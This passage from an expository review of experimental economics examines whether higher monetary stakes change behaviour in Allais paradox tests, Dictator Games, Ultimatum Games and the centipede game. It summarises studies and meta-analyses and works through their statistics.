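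Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko pooled more than 80 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It was likely to appear when the payoffs were large but hypothetical, and some ways of dividing up the probabilities tended to reverse it. The experiments with real payoffs had used relatively small sums, so the effect of large real payoffs remained largely untested.

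### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested the paradox with 955 students from two universities in Nairobi. With small stakes, *X* was 100 Kenyan shillings (about $0.80) and the top prize was 500. With large stakes, *X* was 10,000 shillings, the median student's monthly income, and the top prize was 50,000 (about $400). Everyone also received 400 shillings for taking part. Halevy still lists the study as a working paper, and Gneezy cited it as unpublished in 2026.

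Students in the real-money groups made one choice, from either the first pair or the second, and the experimenters paid them according to the result. This kept the certain option truly certain and prevented the students' first choice from influencing their second. The students who faced hypothetical sums made both choices. Before choosing, everyone had to answer questions about the possible earnings correctly, and the students drew their own random numbers on an independent website.

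The percentages choosing the safer option were:

| Stakes | First pair | Second pair | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 |
| Small, hypothetical | 27.5 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8 | 17.0 | 30.8 |

If everyone followed expected utility, the gap would be zero apart from chance, because the experimenters assigned students to the pairs at random. With real money, the gap widened by about 14 points as the stakes rose (*p* = 0.024). Given the standard error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 points, so it is fairly clear that the gap widened, but not by how much.

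The gap understates how many people break the independence axiom, because people who break it in opposite directions cancel out. Among students who faced large hypothetical sums, 38.4 per cent made the choices Allais predicted and 7.5 per cent did the reverse, so 46 per cent were inconsistent, but the gap was only about 31 points.

Each student in the real-money groups made only one choice, so nobody can count the inconsistent ones, but the percentages limit how many there could have been. With small stakes, at most 19.9 per cent of students could have been inconsistent, and only if no student would have chosen the safer option in both pairs (14.8 + 5.1). With large stakes, at least 24.1 per cent must have been inconsistent. Leaving aside sampling error, violations were therefore more common with large stakes.

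### Did certainty become more attractive?

A rise in violations does not show that large sums made certainty more appealing in itself. With small stakes, only 14.8 per cent of students chose the safer option in the first pair, so the gap between the two pairs could not exceed 14.8 points. Most students took the riskier option in both pairs, which is consistent but may simply mean that they didn't mind losing 80 cents.

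To estimate the effect of this floor, suppose that people's leanings towards the safer option follow a bell curve. Moving from 5.1 to 14.8 per cent then requires certainty to shift everyone's leaning by 0.59 standard deviations. At large stakes, 31.8 per cent chose the safer option in the second pair, and the same shift would raise that to about 55 per cent in the first pair. The predicted gap is therefore 23 points, and the actual gap was 24. On this calculation, almost all of the increase in the gap comes from choices moving away from the floor.

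Comparing odds leads to a similar conclusion. The odds of a safe choice were 3.2 times as high in the first pair as in the second with small stakes, and 2.7 times as high with large stakes. So the larger sums made people more cautious in general, which left many more of them close enough to indifference for certainty to change their choice. The effect of certainty itself may not have changed.

This weakens the claim that high stakes make people less rational, but it doesn't support the claim that they make people more rational. If higher stakes had corrected the error, the pull of certainty should have shrunk towards zero, and there is no clear sign that it did. A fairer comparison would use a smaller top prize at low stakes, such as twice *X*, so that more students would choose the safer option to begin with.

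### Could the gap be random error?

Gneezy and colleagues argue that random error cannot explain the wider gap. Errors pull the percentage of safe choices towards 50, since a person choosing at random would pick each option half the time. With small stakes, both percentages were well below 50, so the true percentages were probably even lower, and the true gap could be at most 14.8 points. With large stakes, error would have lowered the observed 56.0 per cent and raised the observed 31.8 per cent, so the true gap would be wider than 24.1 points.

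The derivation above strengthens their case by showing that the safer option's advantage in expected utility is the same in both pairs. If the same kind of random error affects that advantage each time, as in the logit account, people should choose the safer option equally often in both pairs. Errors can produce a gap only if they are more common in one pair than in the other.

Errors could explain the small-stakes results. If every student really preferred the riskier option, error rates of 14.8 per cent in the first pair and 5.1 per cent in the second would be enough. But errors don't explain the large-stakes results well. If most students really preferred the riskier option, errors could raise the share of safe choices in the first pair to at most 50 per cent, and it was 56. With 159 students, 56 per cent is not reliably above 50, but even a true rate close to 50 would mean that students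 chose almost at random with a month's income at stake. If most students preferred the safer option instead, errors could not have lowered the share of safe choices in the second pair to 31.8 per cent.

Haste does not explain the gaps well either. The median student spent 118 seconds on the decision with small real stakes and 137 seconds with large ones. Leaving out everyone who decided within a minute changed the gaps only slightly, to 11.4 and 25.2 points.

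Random error is a greater concern in a related test, the common ratio version of the paradox. An experimenter first offers a choice between a certain sum and a good chance of a larger one, then divides both chances of winning by the same number. Under expected utility theory, people should again make the same choice both times. But dividing the chances shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, so the same amount of random error is more likely to change the second choice, which can look like a violation. According to Gneezy and colleagues, McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in an experiment with an average payment of $1.51. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) has since proposed a stricter test that remains unbiased under standard models of random choice, and finds that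 the common ratio effect is still highly prevalent in existing data.

### Why other theories allow violations to increase

Many economists have replaced expected utility with theories that relax the independence axiom. Gneezy and colleagues show that the main ones can accommodate more violations at higher stakes. In the best known, rank-dependent utility, people treat probabilities as if they were somewhat different from the real ones. They typically give too much weight to small chances of a large prize and treat 99 per cent as much worse than certainty.

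Let π(*p*) be the weight a person gives to a chance *p* of doing at least as well as some outcome, and let *v* be the value of money, with *v*(0) = 0. The person makes the choices Allais predicted if

π(0.11)/π(0.10) < *v*(5*X*)/*v*(*X*) < 1 + [1 − π(0.99)]/π(0.10).

Under expected utility, the weights equal the probabilities, so both ends of this range are 1.1 and no value can fall between them. If the weights are instead π(0.10) = 0.19, π(0.11) = 0.20 and π(0.99) = 0.91, the range runs from 1.05 to 1.47. A person then makes the Allais choices if five times the money is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to them.

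When *X* is small, five times the money may be worth about three times as much, so the person takes the riskier option in both pairs. As *X* grows, the extra money adds proportionately less value, and this ratio can fall into the range. For example, Holt and Laury's fitted formula implies that, to their American participants, $4.00 was worth 3.2 times as much as $0.80, but $400 was worth only 1.8 times as much as $80. For students in Nairobi, to whom $80 was a month's income, the second ratio may well have been lower.

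This explanation fits the floor calculation, because the person never changes how they treat probabilities. It also implies that violations need not keep rising with the stakes. If *X* became so large that 5*X* was worth less than 1.05 times as much to the person as *X*, they would choose the safer option in both pairs and become consistent again.

This flexibility also makes the Nairobi result a weak test of these theories. They are consistent with the increase, but under other assumptions about the value of money, most would also have been consistent with no change. The result also concerns only one axiom, independence. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note in *Ever since Allais* that theories which relax independence still keep other requirements, such as that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Their experiment was designed to test the whole set of axioms, which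 the Allais choices cannot do.

### Large imaginary sums and small real ones

Most researchers cannot afford to offer each participant a chance to win several months' income. Gneezy and colleagues therefore asked whether large hypothetical sums or small real ones were a better guide to what people do when the stakes are both large and real. Which is better depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

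Large hypothetical stakes predicted how cautious students would be with large real stakes better than small real stakes did, and the difference was significant in both pairs. In the first pair, 56.0 per cent chose the safer option when the stakes were large and real, compared with 47.8 per cent when they were large but hypothetical and 14.8 per cent when they were real but small. In the second pair, the figures were 31.8, 17.0 and 5.1 per cent.

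The evidence about the size of the Allais effect is much weaker. The gap was 6.7 points too wide with large hypothetical stakes and about 14 points too narrow with small real stakes, but the difference in size between these two errors was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.533).

The groups also did slightly different tasks, because the students facing hypothetical sums made two choices. If we count only their first choices, the gap with large hypothetical stakes falls to 23.9 points, almost the same as the 24.1 points found with real money. But this leaves only about 80 students for each pair, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 38 points, and the close match is partly luck.

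Holt and Laury had been more sceptical of hypothetical choices, because multiplying imaginary payoffs by up to 90 barely changed the number of safe choices. In Nairobi, multiplying imaginary payoffs by 100 raised the share of safe choices in the first Allais pair from 27.5% to 47.8%. The two experiments differed in many ways that could matter. Holt and Laury's participants worked through a list and almost always chose between two risky options, while the first Allais pair includes a certain sum. The largest safe payment in Holt and Laury's list was only $180, much less than a month's income for most Americans. People may find it easier to imagine being careful with a month's income than with $180.

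The results conflict less on whether small real payoffs or large hypothetical ones are the better substitute for large real payoffs. In Holt and Laury's 2005 experiment, people made an average of 5.7 safe choices with either substitute and 6.7 when the large payoffs were real. Neither substitute captured the extra caution. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* interprets Holt and Laury's earlier results the same way. Hypothetical sums therefore did better than small real ones in Nairobi and no worse in the United States. Gneezy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kühberger and colleagues (2002), in which hypothetical choices about the full amounts came much closer than real choices about scaled-down amounts to the caution people showed when the stakes rose 25-fold.

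In both Nairobi and the United States, people underestimated how careful they would be with large real sums. In Nairobi, this was clearest in the second pair, where safe choices were nearly twice as common with real money as with hypothetical money. With small sums the error was reversed, and students who imagined playing for 100 shillings chose the safer option more often than those who could really win it.

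## Do people give less in the Dictator Game when more money is at stake?

When people in the Dictator Game have a larger sum to divide, they usually give away more money but a slightly smaller share of it. For example, *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments* (Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks, 2005) found that dictators gave an average of $3.30 out of $10 and $25 out of $100, so the share fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

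Researchers mostly report the share of the money that dictators give away. People who cared only about their own money would give nothing, whatever the sum, so if the share falls as the stakes rise, behaviour moves closer to that prediction. But this would be poor evidence of better reasoning, because a dictator has almost nothing to work out.

### Is giving a mistake?

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether people are consistent in how they give money to strangers. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner, and varied what a token was worth to each person. In one decision, the student had 60 tokens, each worth 20 cents if kept and 10 cents if passed on. In another, a token was worth 10 cents if kept and 20 cents if passed on. Each student made at least eight such decisions, and the experimenters picked one at random to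 pay out.

Suppose a student chooses $2 for themselves and $5 for their partner when they could have had $6 and $3. In a second decision, they choose $5 for themselves and $2 for their partner when they could have had $3 and $6. If the student prefers both people to have more, the first choice implies that they prefer $2 and $5 to $5 and $2, because they turned down $6 and $3, which is better for both people than $5 and $2. The second choice implies the opposite, because they turned down $3 and $6, which is better for both people than $2 and $5. These contradictory choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the paper's title.

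Only 18 of the 176 students broke this rule or two related ones, and 15 of those 18 came very close to following the rules. Simulated students who chose at random broke the rules 78 per cent of the time when they made eight decisions and 95 per cent when they made eleven. The real students were consistent in different ways. About 23 per cent always kept everything, 14 per cent always made the two payments equal, and 6 per cent gave each token to whoever would get more money from it. The rest followed one of these patterns less exactly.

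Consistency is a modest standard, since someone who splits every sum equally without thinking would meet it, and someone who gives only to impress the experimenter might too. The students also earned ordinary laboratory sums, averaging $9.60 in most sessions. But the generous students were almost perfectly consistent, which removes the main reason for calling generosity an error. If larger sums made such people keep more, they would be moving from one defensible choice to another.

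### The average effect across experiments

In *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (2019), Larney, Rotella and Barclay give the most careful estimate of the effect of stakes. They searched four databases and asked for unpublished work on three academic mailing lists and Twitter. They kept only experiments in which two adults divided real money, the experimenters varied the sum, and both people knew how much there was. The money also had to be a windfall, because people give away less of what they have earned.

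These rules excluded 80 papers. Eleven of those used hypothetical money, and another eleven did not report enough detail to calculate an effect. The remaining 21 papers provided 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants:

| | Dictator Game | Ultimatum Game |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 18 | 13 |
| Participants | 1,879 | 1,354 |
| Median larger sum | $20 | $100 |
| Median ratio of larger sum to smaller | 4.5 | 10 |
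| Average fall in the share offered, in standard deviations | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.022 to 0.269 | −0.101 to 0.135 |

The fall in Dictator Game giving is small. If the shares people give have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a fall of 0.145 standard deviations is less than 4 points, or about 36 cents out of $10. The interval runs from almost no effect to a fall of about 7 points.

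In the Ultimatum Game, the average offer hardly changed. One likely reason is that proposers who offer less risk rejection, and they have more to lose when the sum is larger. But the difference between the two games was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16), so stakes may affect them more similarly than the table suggests.

An average effect this small is easy to miss in a single experiment. Only three of the 18 Dictator Game comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three showed a fall in giving. This helps explain why Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, found no clear pattern when they reviewed the literature without pooling the results.

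Larney and colleagues tested whether small experiments tended to report larger effects than big ones, which would suggest that researchers had published only the striking results. They found no significant evidence of this (*p* = 0.21). Researchers also had less reason than usual to hide a null result, since early researchers were reassured to find that cheap experiments gave the same answers as expensive ones. Leaving out studies could still have biased the meta-analysis's average upwards. Some papers report an insignificant difference only as "n.s.", without the numbers a meta-analysis needs. Larney and colleagues also had to leave out an experiment by List and Cherry (2008), which found no significant difference between sums of $20 and $100, because the data were no longer available.

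Engel (2011) reached a similar conclusion in a meta-analysis of Dictator Games of all kinds, not just those designed to test stakes. Dictators gave an average of 28 per cent of the money, and a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing. Among the experiments that varied the sum, stakes explained about 3.6 per cent of the variation in giving. Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis and found it robust, except for its treatment of games in which dictators can also take money from the other person.

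### Does a much larger sum have a much larger effect?

A median of $20 is hardly a high stake, so the small average effect might reflect small differences in pay. Larney and colleagues found some support for this in the Dictator Game. The more the experimenters multiplied the sum, the more the share tended to fall, with a correlation of 0.41 (*p* = 0.09). If *R* is the ratio of the larger sum to the smaller one, their fitted line for the fall in standard deviations is

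*d* = −0.048 + 0.243 log₁₀(*R*).

This predicts a fall of 0.44 standard deviations when the sum is a hundred times larger, or about 11 percentage points on the earlier assumption.

The correlation in Larney and colleagues' list of results depends heavily on one small experiment. Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) had people in Bangladesh divide either a day's wages or a hundred days' wages. When dictators decided how much to give, those with the larger sum gave a much smaller share, a fall of 1.10 standard deviations. When the experimenters described the same decision as taking money from the other person, the share did not fall. Each version had only 45 participants. Without the giving version, the correlation almost disappears, although the average effect barely changes.

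Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, with only 40 dictators at an American college, illustrates the problem with small samples. The average share given away fell from 33 per cent of $10 to 25 per cent of the larger sum, and they concluded that stakes had no effect because the fall was not statistically significant. But their data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 7 percentage points to a fall of about 23. One dictator gave away the entire $10, and without that person the average for the smaller sum would have been 29 per cent.

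Hopp ran a much larger test in *High Incentives without High Cost*, with 708 German dictators whose households had less than €2,000 a month after tax. Each divided either €10 or €100. Hopp also separated the value of the money from the size of the number on the screen, because people may react to "100" as a bigger number whatever it is worth. Whether they had €10 or €100, some dictators saw it as 10 points and others as 100 points. On average, dictators gave away between 39 and 41 per cent in all four groups.

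With this many people, the experiment can rule out a fall of more than about 3 percentage points between €10 and €100. But Hopp paid only one dictator in five, so the expected values of the two sums were €2 and €20. Dictators may have cared less about money they probably wouldn't receive.

People may give a smaller share only when the sum is large relative to their incomes. In an online experiment by Raihani and colleagues (2013), included in Larney and colleagues' meta-analysis, participants in India and the United States divided $1, $5 or $10. The Indian participants gave a smaller share of the larger sums, by 0.32 standard deviations, while the Americans' share did not change. This would fit with $10 mattering more to the Indian participants, but the difference between the countries was not quite statistically significant.

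*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* describes an experiment with much larger real prizes, in which 516 participants could win €5, €100 or €1,000 in a lottery. They promised a fraction of the prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The fraction fell as the prize grew, but people still promised about 20 per cent of the €1,000 prize, which was roughly a month's salary for someone their age. The number who promised half hardly changed, but promises of the whole prize, the most common choice in charity experiments with ordinary stakes, disappeared.

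Giving to charity differs from giving to an anonymous stranger, so the percentages may not carry over to the standard game. The results still show that the average share given can fall without everyone becoming a little less generous. Here, people rarely gave away all of a large prize, though they seem to have found it easy to give away all of a small one.

Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, went higher still by using imaginary money. They asked 524 Czech biology students how they would divide sums between 20 and 200,000 crowns, or about $1 to $10,000:

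| Imaginary sum | Average share given | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 28.3% | $0.28 |
| $10 | 27.9% | $2.79 |
| $100 | 24.7% | $24.70 |
| $1,000 | 23.6% | $236 |
| $10,000 | 23.3% | $2,330 |

Making the sum 10,000 times as large lowered the share given by 5 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant, but the size of the sum explained only about 1 per cent of the variation between answers. The result is less convincing because the students had no money at stake.

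### Real and imaginary generosity

Generosity with imaginary money costs nothing, so one would expect people to give less when the money is real, and early experiments found that they did. In Sefton (1992), dictators gave about half as much on average when they divided a real $5 instead of an imaginary $5. Forsythe and colleagues (1994) also found more selfish choices with real money, but their dictators gave a similar share when the real amount doubled, 22.2 per cent of $5 and 23.3 per cent of $10.

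Later results are mixed. Ben-Ner and colleagues (2008) found no significant difference between real and hypothetical giving. *Shall we pay all* reports that removing payment altogether led to fewer purely selfish choices and more equal splits. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, compared $1 stakes with no stakes in four online games. In the Dictator Game, people were again more selfish when the money was real, but the experiment had only 756 participants, fewer than a hundred for each game and payment condition.

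Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, ran a larger test with 1,195 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone decided how to split £1 with a stranger. The experimenters told one group that the payments were real, a second that one person in ten would be paid, and a third that the payments were hypothetical. On average, each group chose to give about 42 per cent.

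Answers varied less when the money was hypothetical, a difference the averages don't show. Studies usually find the opposite, that payment makes results less scattered. Equal splits were 6 to 10 percentage points more common in the hypothetical group than in the paid groups, and gifts of the whole pound were 2 or 3 points less common. The proportion who kept everything did not differ significantly.

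The usual finding relies on unpaid people making more careless errors. In the Dictator Game, splitting the money equally is an obvious and respectable answer for an unpaid person, and many may choose it because it costs them nothing. When the money is real, people have to decide how much they want to keep, and they differ on that. So the narrower spread in the hypothetical group doesn't show that its members thought harder.

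Brañas-Garza and colleagues repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. This time people gave less when the money was real. They gave 31.4 per cent when everyone was paid and 41.1 per cent when the money was hypothetical. Those with a one in ten chance of payment gave 42.4 per cent, much like the hypothetical group. A 10 per cent chance of dividing £5 is worth only 50 pence on average, so they may have felt they had little at stake. This is a reason to be cautious about Hopp's result, since four out of five of the dictators in that study received nothing from their decisions.

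Giving was about 10 percentage points lower with a real £5 than with a real £1, but the larger sum may not be the cause, because the two results came from separate experiments four years apart. Participants in the second were 45 years old on average, compared with 32 in the first, and the first group had also answered questions about risk and patience before they played. The comparison between real and hypothetical £5 is much stronger evidence, because the experimenters assigned people to those groups at random.

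Another problem is that people may not believe that hypothetical money is hypothetical. In a third experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 299 people one of three sets of unpaid instructions for the £5 game, and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money:

| Instructions | Average estimated chance of real payment | Share of people certain there was none |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% |
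| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
| The money is "not real" | 10% | 70% |

People gave 31.4 per cent when the £5 was real, 33 per cent when they read that the money was hypothetical, and 41 per cent when they read that it was not real. So some experiments may find no difference between real and hypothetical giving because many people in the unpaid group thought they might be paid.

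This explanation doesn't fit all the results. In the previous experiment, people who read the word "hypothetical" gave 41 per cent, not 33. The new participants had to estimate the chance of payment just before they decided, and the question may have made them think about real money. The 18 people who were certain of payment gave less on average than the others, but they were too few for the difference to be significant.

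### Why might the share fall?

The most common explanation is that fairness costs more when the sum is larger. An equal split costs a dictator $5 when the sum is $10 and $500 when it is $1,000. Karagözoğlu and Urhan attribute one version of this argument to the economist Lester Telser, who treated fairness as something people buy less of when its price rises.

In any standard Dictator Game, giving away one more dollar costs the dictator one dollar, however large the sum. Andreoni and Miller varied this price. When the dictator had to give up $4 for each dollar the other person received, students passed on 8.5 per cent of their tokens. When it cost them only 25 cents, they passed on 37 per cent. People do respond to the price of giving, but a larger sum doesn't change the price of each dollar given. It only raises the cost of giving a particular share of the sum.

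A simple model shows when that would matter. Suppose a dictator has *m* dollars and gives away a share *s*. They dislike giving less than half, and this discomfort is worth *k*(0.5 − *s*)² dollars to them. They maximise

*m*(1 − *s*) − *k*(0.5 − *s*)².

The best share to give is 0.5 − *m*/(2*k*), or zero once *m* reaches *k*. If *k* is $50, the dictator gives $4 out of $10, $6 out of $20, $4 out of $40, and nothing out of $50 or more. The share falls from 40 to 30 to 10 per cent and then to zero, while the amount first rises and then falls.

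This steep fall depends on assuming that the hundredth dollar is worth as much to the dictator as the first. If each doubling of their money is worth the same to them instead, the first term becomes ln(*m*(1 − *s*)) = ln *m* + ln(1 − *s*). Since ln *m* is the same whatever share they choose, the amount at stake doesn't affect their choice. The utility functions that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their students also imply a constant share, but those students divided only $6 to $10 in the standard version of the game, which is too narrow a range to test this.

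As the stakes rise, people come much closer to giving a constant share than to cutting it steeply. The higher cost of fairness can explain why the share drops by a few percentage points, and why few people promise a charity all of €1,000. But there is no sign that most people stop giving once the sum is large enough, at least up to about a month's income.

People may also give to look good, to the experimenter or to themselves. This costs them little when the sum is small and nothing when it is imaginary. The results with £5 fit this account, because people gave more when the money was imaginary. Two experiments from 1996, cited by Andreoni and Miller, also support it. They used a "double blind" procedure, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Dictators gave 9.2 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other, well below the usual average.

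Anonymity does not always reduce giving, however. Hopp's experiment was also double blind, and its dictators gave 40 per cent. More importantly, evidence that people care about looking good does not show that they care less about it when the sum is larger. Keeping $900 out of $1,000 might look worse than keeping $9 out of $10. To test this, an experimenter would need to vary both the sum and the anonymity in the same experiment. If concern for appearances explains the fall, the share given should drop with larger sums when others can see the choice, and drop less when nobody can.

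Larger sums could also lower the average gift by preventing careless gifts. Carelessness may explain an occasional odd choice, such as the student's decision to give away all $10 in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment. But it is a poor explanation for the charity results, where giving everything was so common that it is unlikely to have been a mistake. In the £1 experiment, giving everything was also slightly *more* common when the money was real.

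Finally, dictators are usually dividing money they didn't earn. People are less generous with earned money, so windfalls help to explain why dictators give away so much in these experiments. Windfalls don't explain why the share given falls as the sum rises, because both the smaller and the larger sums were windfalls in the experiments that Larney and colleagues combined. Perhaps people treat an unexpected $10 as something to split with others and an unexpected month's salary as their own. If so, the share should fall less with larger sums when dictators have earned the money, because they would regard even the small sum as theirs.

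## Do higher stakes bring strategic play closer to equilibrium?

In most games, unlike the Dictator Game, players have to predict what others will do, and a move that is a mistake in theory can be the best one against the people actually playing. Higher pay could therefore make people reason better and still leave their play far from equilibrium. It can also move play towards equilibrium without anyone reasoning better, as seems to happen in the Ultimatum Game.

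In the Ultimatum Game, a purely selfish proposer would offer as little as possible, and a purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount. When the sum is $10, refusing a 10 per cent offer costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9. When it is $1,000, refusing costs them $100 and $900. Either way, the responder gives up about 11 cents for each dollar the proposer loses.

Whether the larger sum should change the responder's mind depends on how much more they want to punish a larger insult. Suppose unequal divisions bother them in proportion to the gap in dollars, so that accepting a share *s* of *M* dollars is worth

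*sM* − α(1 − 2*s*)*M*

and rejecting it is worth nothing. *M* then makes no difference, and they accept whenever *s* is above α/(1 + 2α). If α is 0.5, they refuse anything below 25 per cent, whether the sum is $10 or $1 million. But suppose punishing a mean offer is worth a fixed $20 to them. They then refuse 10 per cent of $10 and accept 10 per cent of $1,000. A 1993 theory by Rabin resembles this second case. As Karagözoğlu and Urhan explain, it puts an upper limit on the satisfaction people get from fairness but no limit on the value of money, so rejections should disappear when the stakes are high enough.

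### What responders turn down

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, ran their experiment in Slovakia, where pairs divided 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Each of the 82 responders played ten rounds, each time with a different anonymous proposer. They rejected the following percentages of offers:

| Share offered | 60 crowns | 300 crowns | 1,500 crowns |
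|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49.5% | 10 (5 of 52) | 5 (4 of 75) | 0 (0 of 15) |
| 40 to 44.5% | 24 (14 of 59) | 13 (9 of 72) | 5 (4 of 81) |
| 35 to 39.5% | 41 (11 of 27) | 10 (3 of 31) | 0 (0 of 13) |
| Under 35% | 56 (10 of 18) | 37 (22 of 59) | 37 (17 of 46) |
| All offers under half | 26 (40 of 156) | 16 (38 of 237) | 14 (21 of 155) |

The row for offers under 35 per cent probably understates the effect of the largest sum, because 20 of its 46 offers at 1,500 crowns were below 25 per cent, compared with only one of its 18 offers at 60 crowns. After allowing for the size of the offer and each responder's general tendency to reject, Slonim and Roth found significantly fewer rejections at both of the higher stakes. Their model implies that responders would reject a 25 per cent offer 78 per cent of the time at 60 crowns and 33 per cent at 1,500.

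Even when the sum to divide was 1,500 crowns, three responders each turned down an offer of 600, about 25 hours' wages.

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used larger sums still. Indonesian students first played for 5,000 rupiah (about $2.50), then again for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. The largest sum was about three times their monthly spending. In the second round, responders accepted 69 per cent of offers at 5,000 rupiah, 91 per cent at 40,000 and 90 per cent at 200,000. When offered the same share, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept with 200,000 rupiah at stake than with 5,000.

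Cameron's statistical evidence is weaker than Slonim and Roth's. The 17-point difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.045), and a test of all three sums together found no significant difference (*p* = 0.18). One student turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly that student's monthly spending.

### Why proposers rarely make low offers

In the Slovak experiment, even a proposer who cared only about money would have split 60 crowns equally if he or she had known the rejection rates. Responders almost always accepted an equal split, so it earned the proposer an average of about 49 per cent of the sum. After allowing for rejections, offers of about 47 per cent earned proposers an average of 48 per cent, offers of about 42 per cent earned 44, and offers of about 37 per cent earned only 37.

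At 1,500 crowns, an offer of about 37 per cent earned the proposer 63 per cent of the sum, because responders accepted all 13 offers of around that size. But proposers couldn't know this in advance. In the first round, offers averaged 45, 46 and 42 per cent for the three sums, and the differences were not significant. Over the ten rounds, offers fell among proposers who had started at 35 per cent or more and were playing for the two larger sums, but not among similar proposers playing for 60 crowns. Slonim and Roth suggest that proposers at the higher stakes learned they could offer less without being refused so often.

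Cameron's proposers played only twice and did not lower their offers when the stakes rose. In the group that moved from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah, the number of proposers offering less than 20 per cent fell from nine of 37 to three. Proposers' caution about losing a larger sum may have offset any temptation to offer less because responders were more willing to accept.

Proposers seldom make low offers, so researchers see few of the responses they most want to study. More than three-quarters of the 820 Slovak offers were for at least 40 per cent, and responders seldom reject such offers at any stakes. Slonim and Roth simulated 500 experiments in which higher stakes reduced rejections by the amount they had estimated. They found a significant difference between the lowest and highest stakes in less than 5 per cent of the simulations when they used only the first round, and in all of them when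 they used all ten rounds.

This makes earlier null results much less informative. For example, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) found that responders rejected three of 24 offers to divide $10 and five of 27 offers to divide $100. A real effect could easily go undetected in samples that small.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) addressed the shortage of low offers by giving proposers instructions that encouraged them, explaining why a responder who wanted money should accept almost nothing. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 88 per cent of offers were below 30 per cent of the stake. The 458 participants, from eight Indian villages, each played once for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, which ranged from about 1.6 to 1,600 hours' pay.

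In one condition of the experiment, responders rejected 46, 36, 20 and 0 per cent of offers as the sum at stake rose. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a blog summary of the paper, reports one rejection in 24 games at the highest stakes, about a year's income. When the stakes were about a month's income, responders rejected more than a quarter of offers. Better offers can't explain the fall in rejections, because the average share offered also fell as the stakes rose.

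With only 24 games at the highest stakes, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The experiment also provides little evidence about how proposers would behave without the encouragement. But it is good evidence that responders accept much smaller shares when refusing would cost them weeks of income.

### Better reasoning or costlier punishment?

A responder who understands the instructions knows that accepting an offer brings in some money and refusing it brings in none, so a larger sum seems unlikely to help them work out anything more.

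Carelessness doesn't explain the rejections well either. If people refused money mainly because small amounts weren't worth thinking about, they would refuse small amounts most often. In Slovakia, responders rejected 10 per cent of offers worth 27 to 30 crowns, which were nearly half of the 60 crowns being divided. But they rejected nine of 16 offers worth 300 to 370 crowns, which were less than a quarter of 1,500. Responders were clearly reacting to the share as well as the amount.

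An experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2014), which Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, tests the two explanations more directly. Responders in China received unfair offers from people in some rounds and from computers in others. Multiplying the sum by about a hundred reduced rejections only when the offers came from people. If the larger sum had only made responders more attentive, it should have reduced rejections of the computers' offers too. The study had only 28 participants, but its result fits the idea that higher stakes make people less willing to pay to punish someone.

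Cameron's students also rejected more offers when the money was imaginary and turning down an unfair offer cost them nothing. They accepted only 55 per cent of offers when dividing an imaginary 200,000 rupiah, compared with 90 per cent when the money was real, although average offers were similar.

Higher stakes therefore bring responders closer to the selfish benchmark, but probably by changing how much they are willing to give up for fairness. Larger offers may also seem less insulting. Someone might be insulted by $1 out of $10 but welcome $10,000 out of $100,000. The experiments don't separate this effect from the higher cost of refusing.

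The satisfaction of punishing also doesn't seem to have a fixed value in dollars. When Straub and Murnighan (1995) asked people for the smallest offer they would accept, the average was about 20 per cent for sums between $10 and $100, 17 per cent for an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5 per cent for an imaginary $1 million. If people put a fixed value on punishment, they would have accepted a far smaller share of the $1 million, assuming they answered sincerely.

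### Games that are hard to work out

Higher stakes are more likely to improve reasoning when the right move is hard to find. The centipede game is a standard test because finding its equilibrium requires players to reason backwards from the end. In the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) studied in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, two players take turns to stop or pass. If the first player stops immediately, they get 40 cents and the other player gets 10. Each pass doubles both amounts and switches which player would get the larger one. If nobody stops, the first player gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60.

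On the last move, the second player can stop and get $3.20 or pass and get $1.60, so they should stop. The first player, foreseeing this, should stop on the third move and take $1.60, because passing would leave them with 80 cents. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move. In equilibrium, the first player therefore stops at once, and the pair get a total of 50 cents instead of a possible $8.

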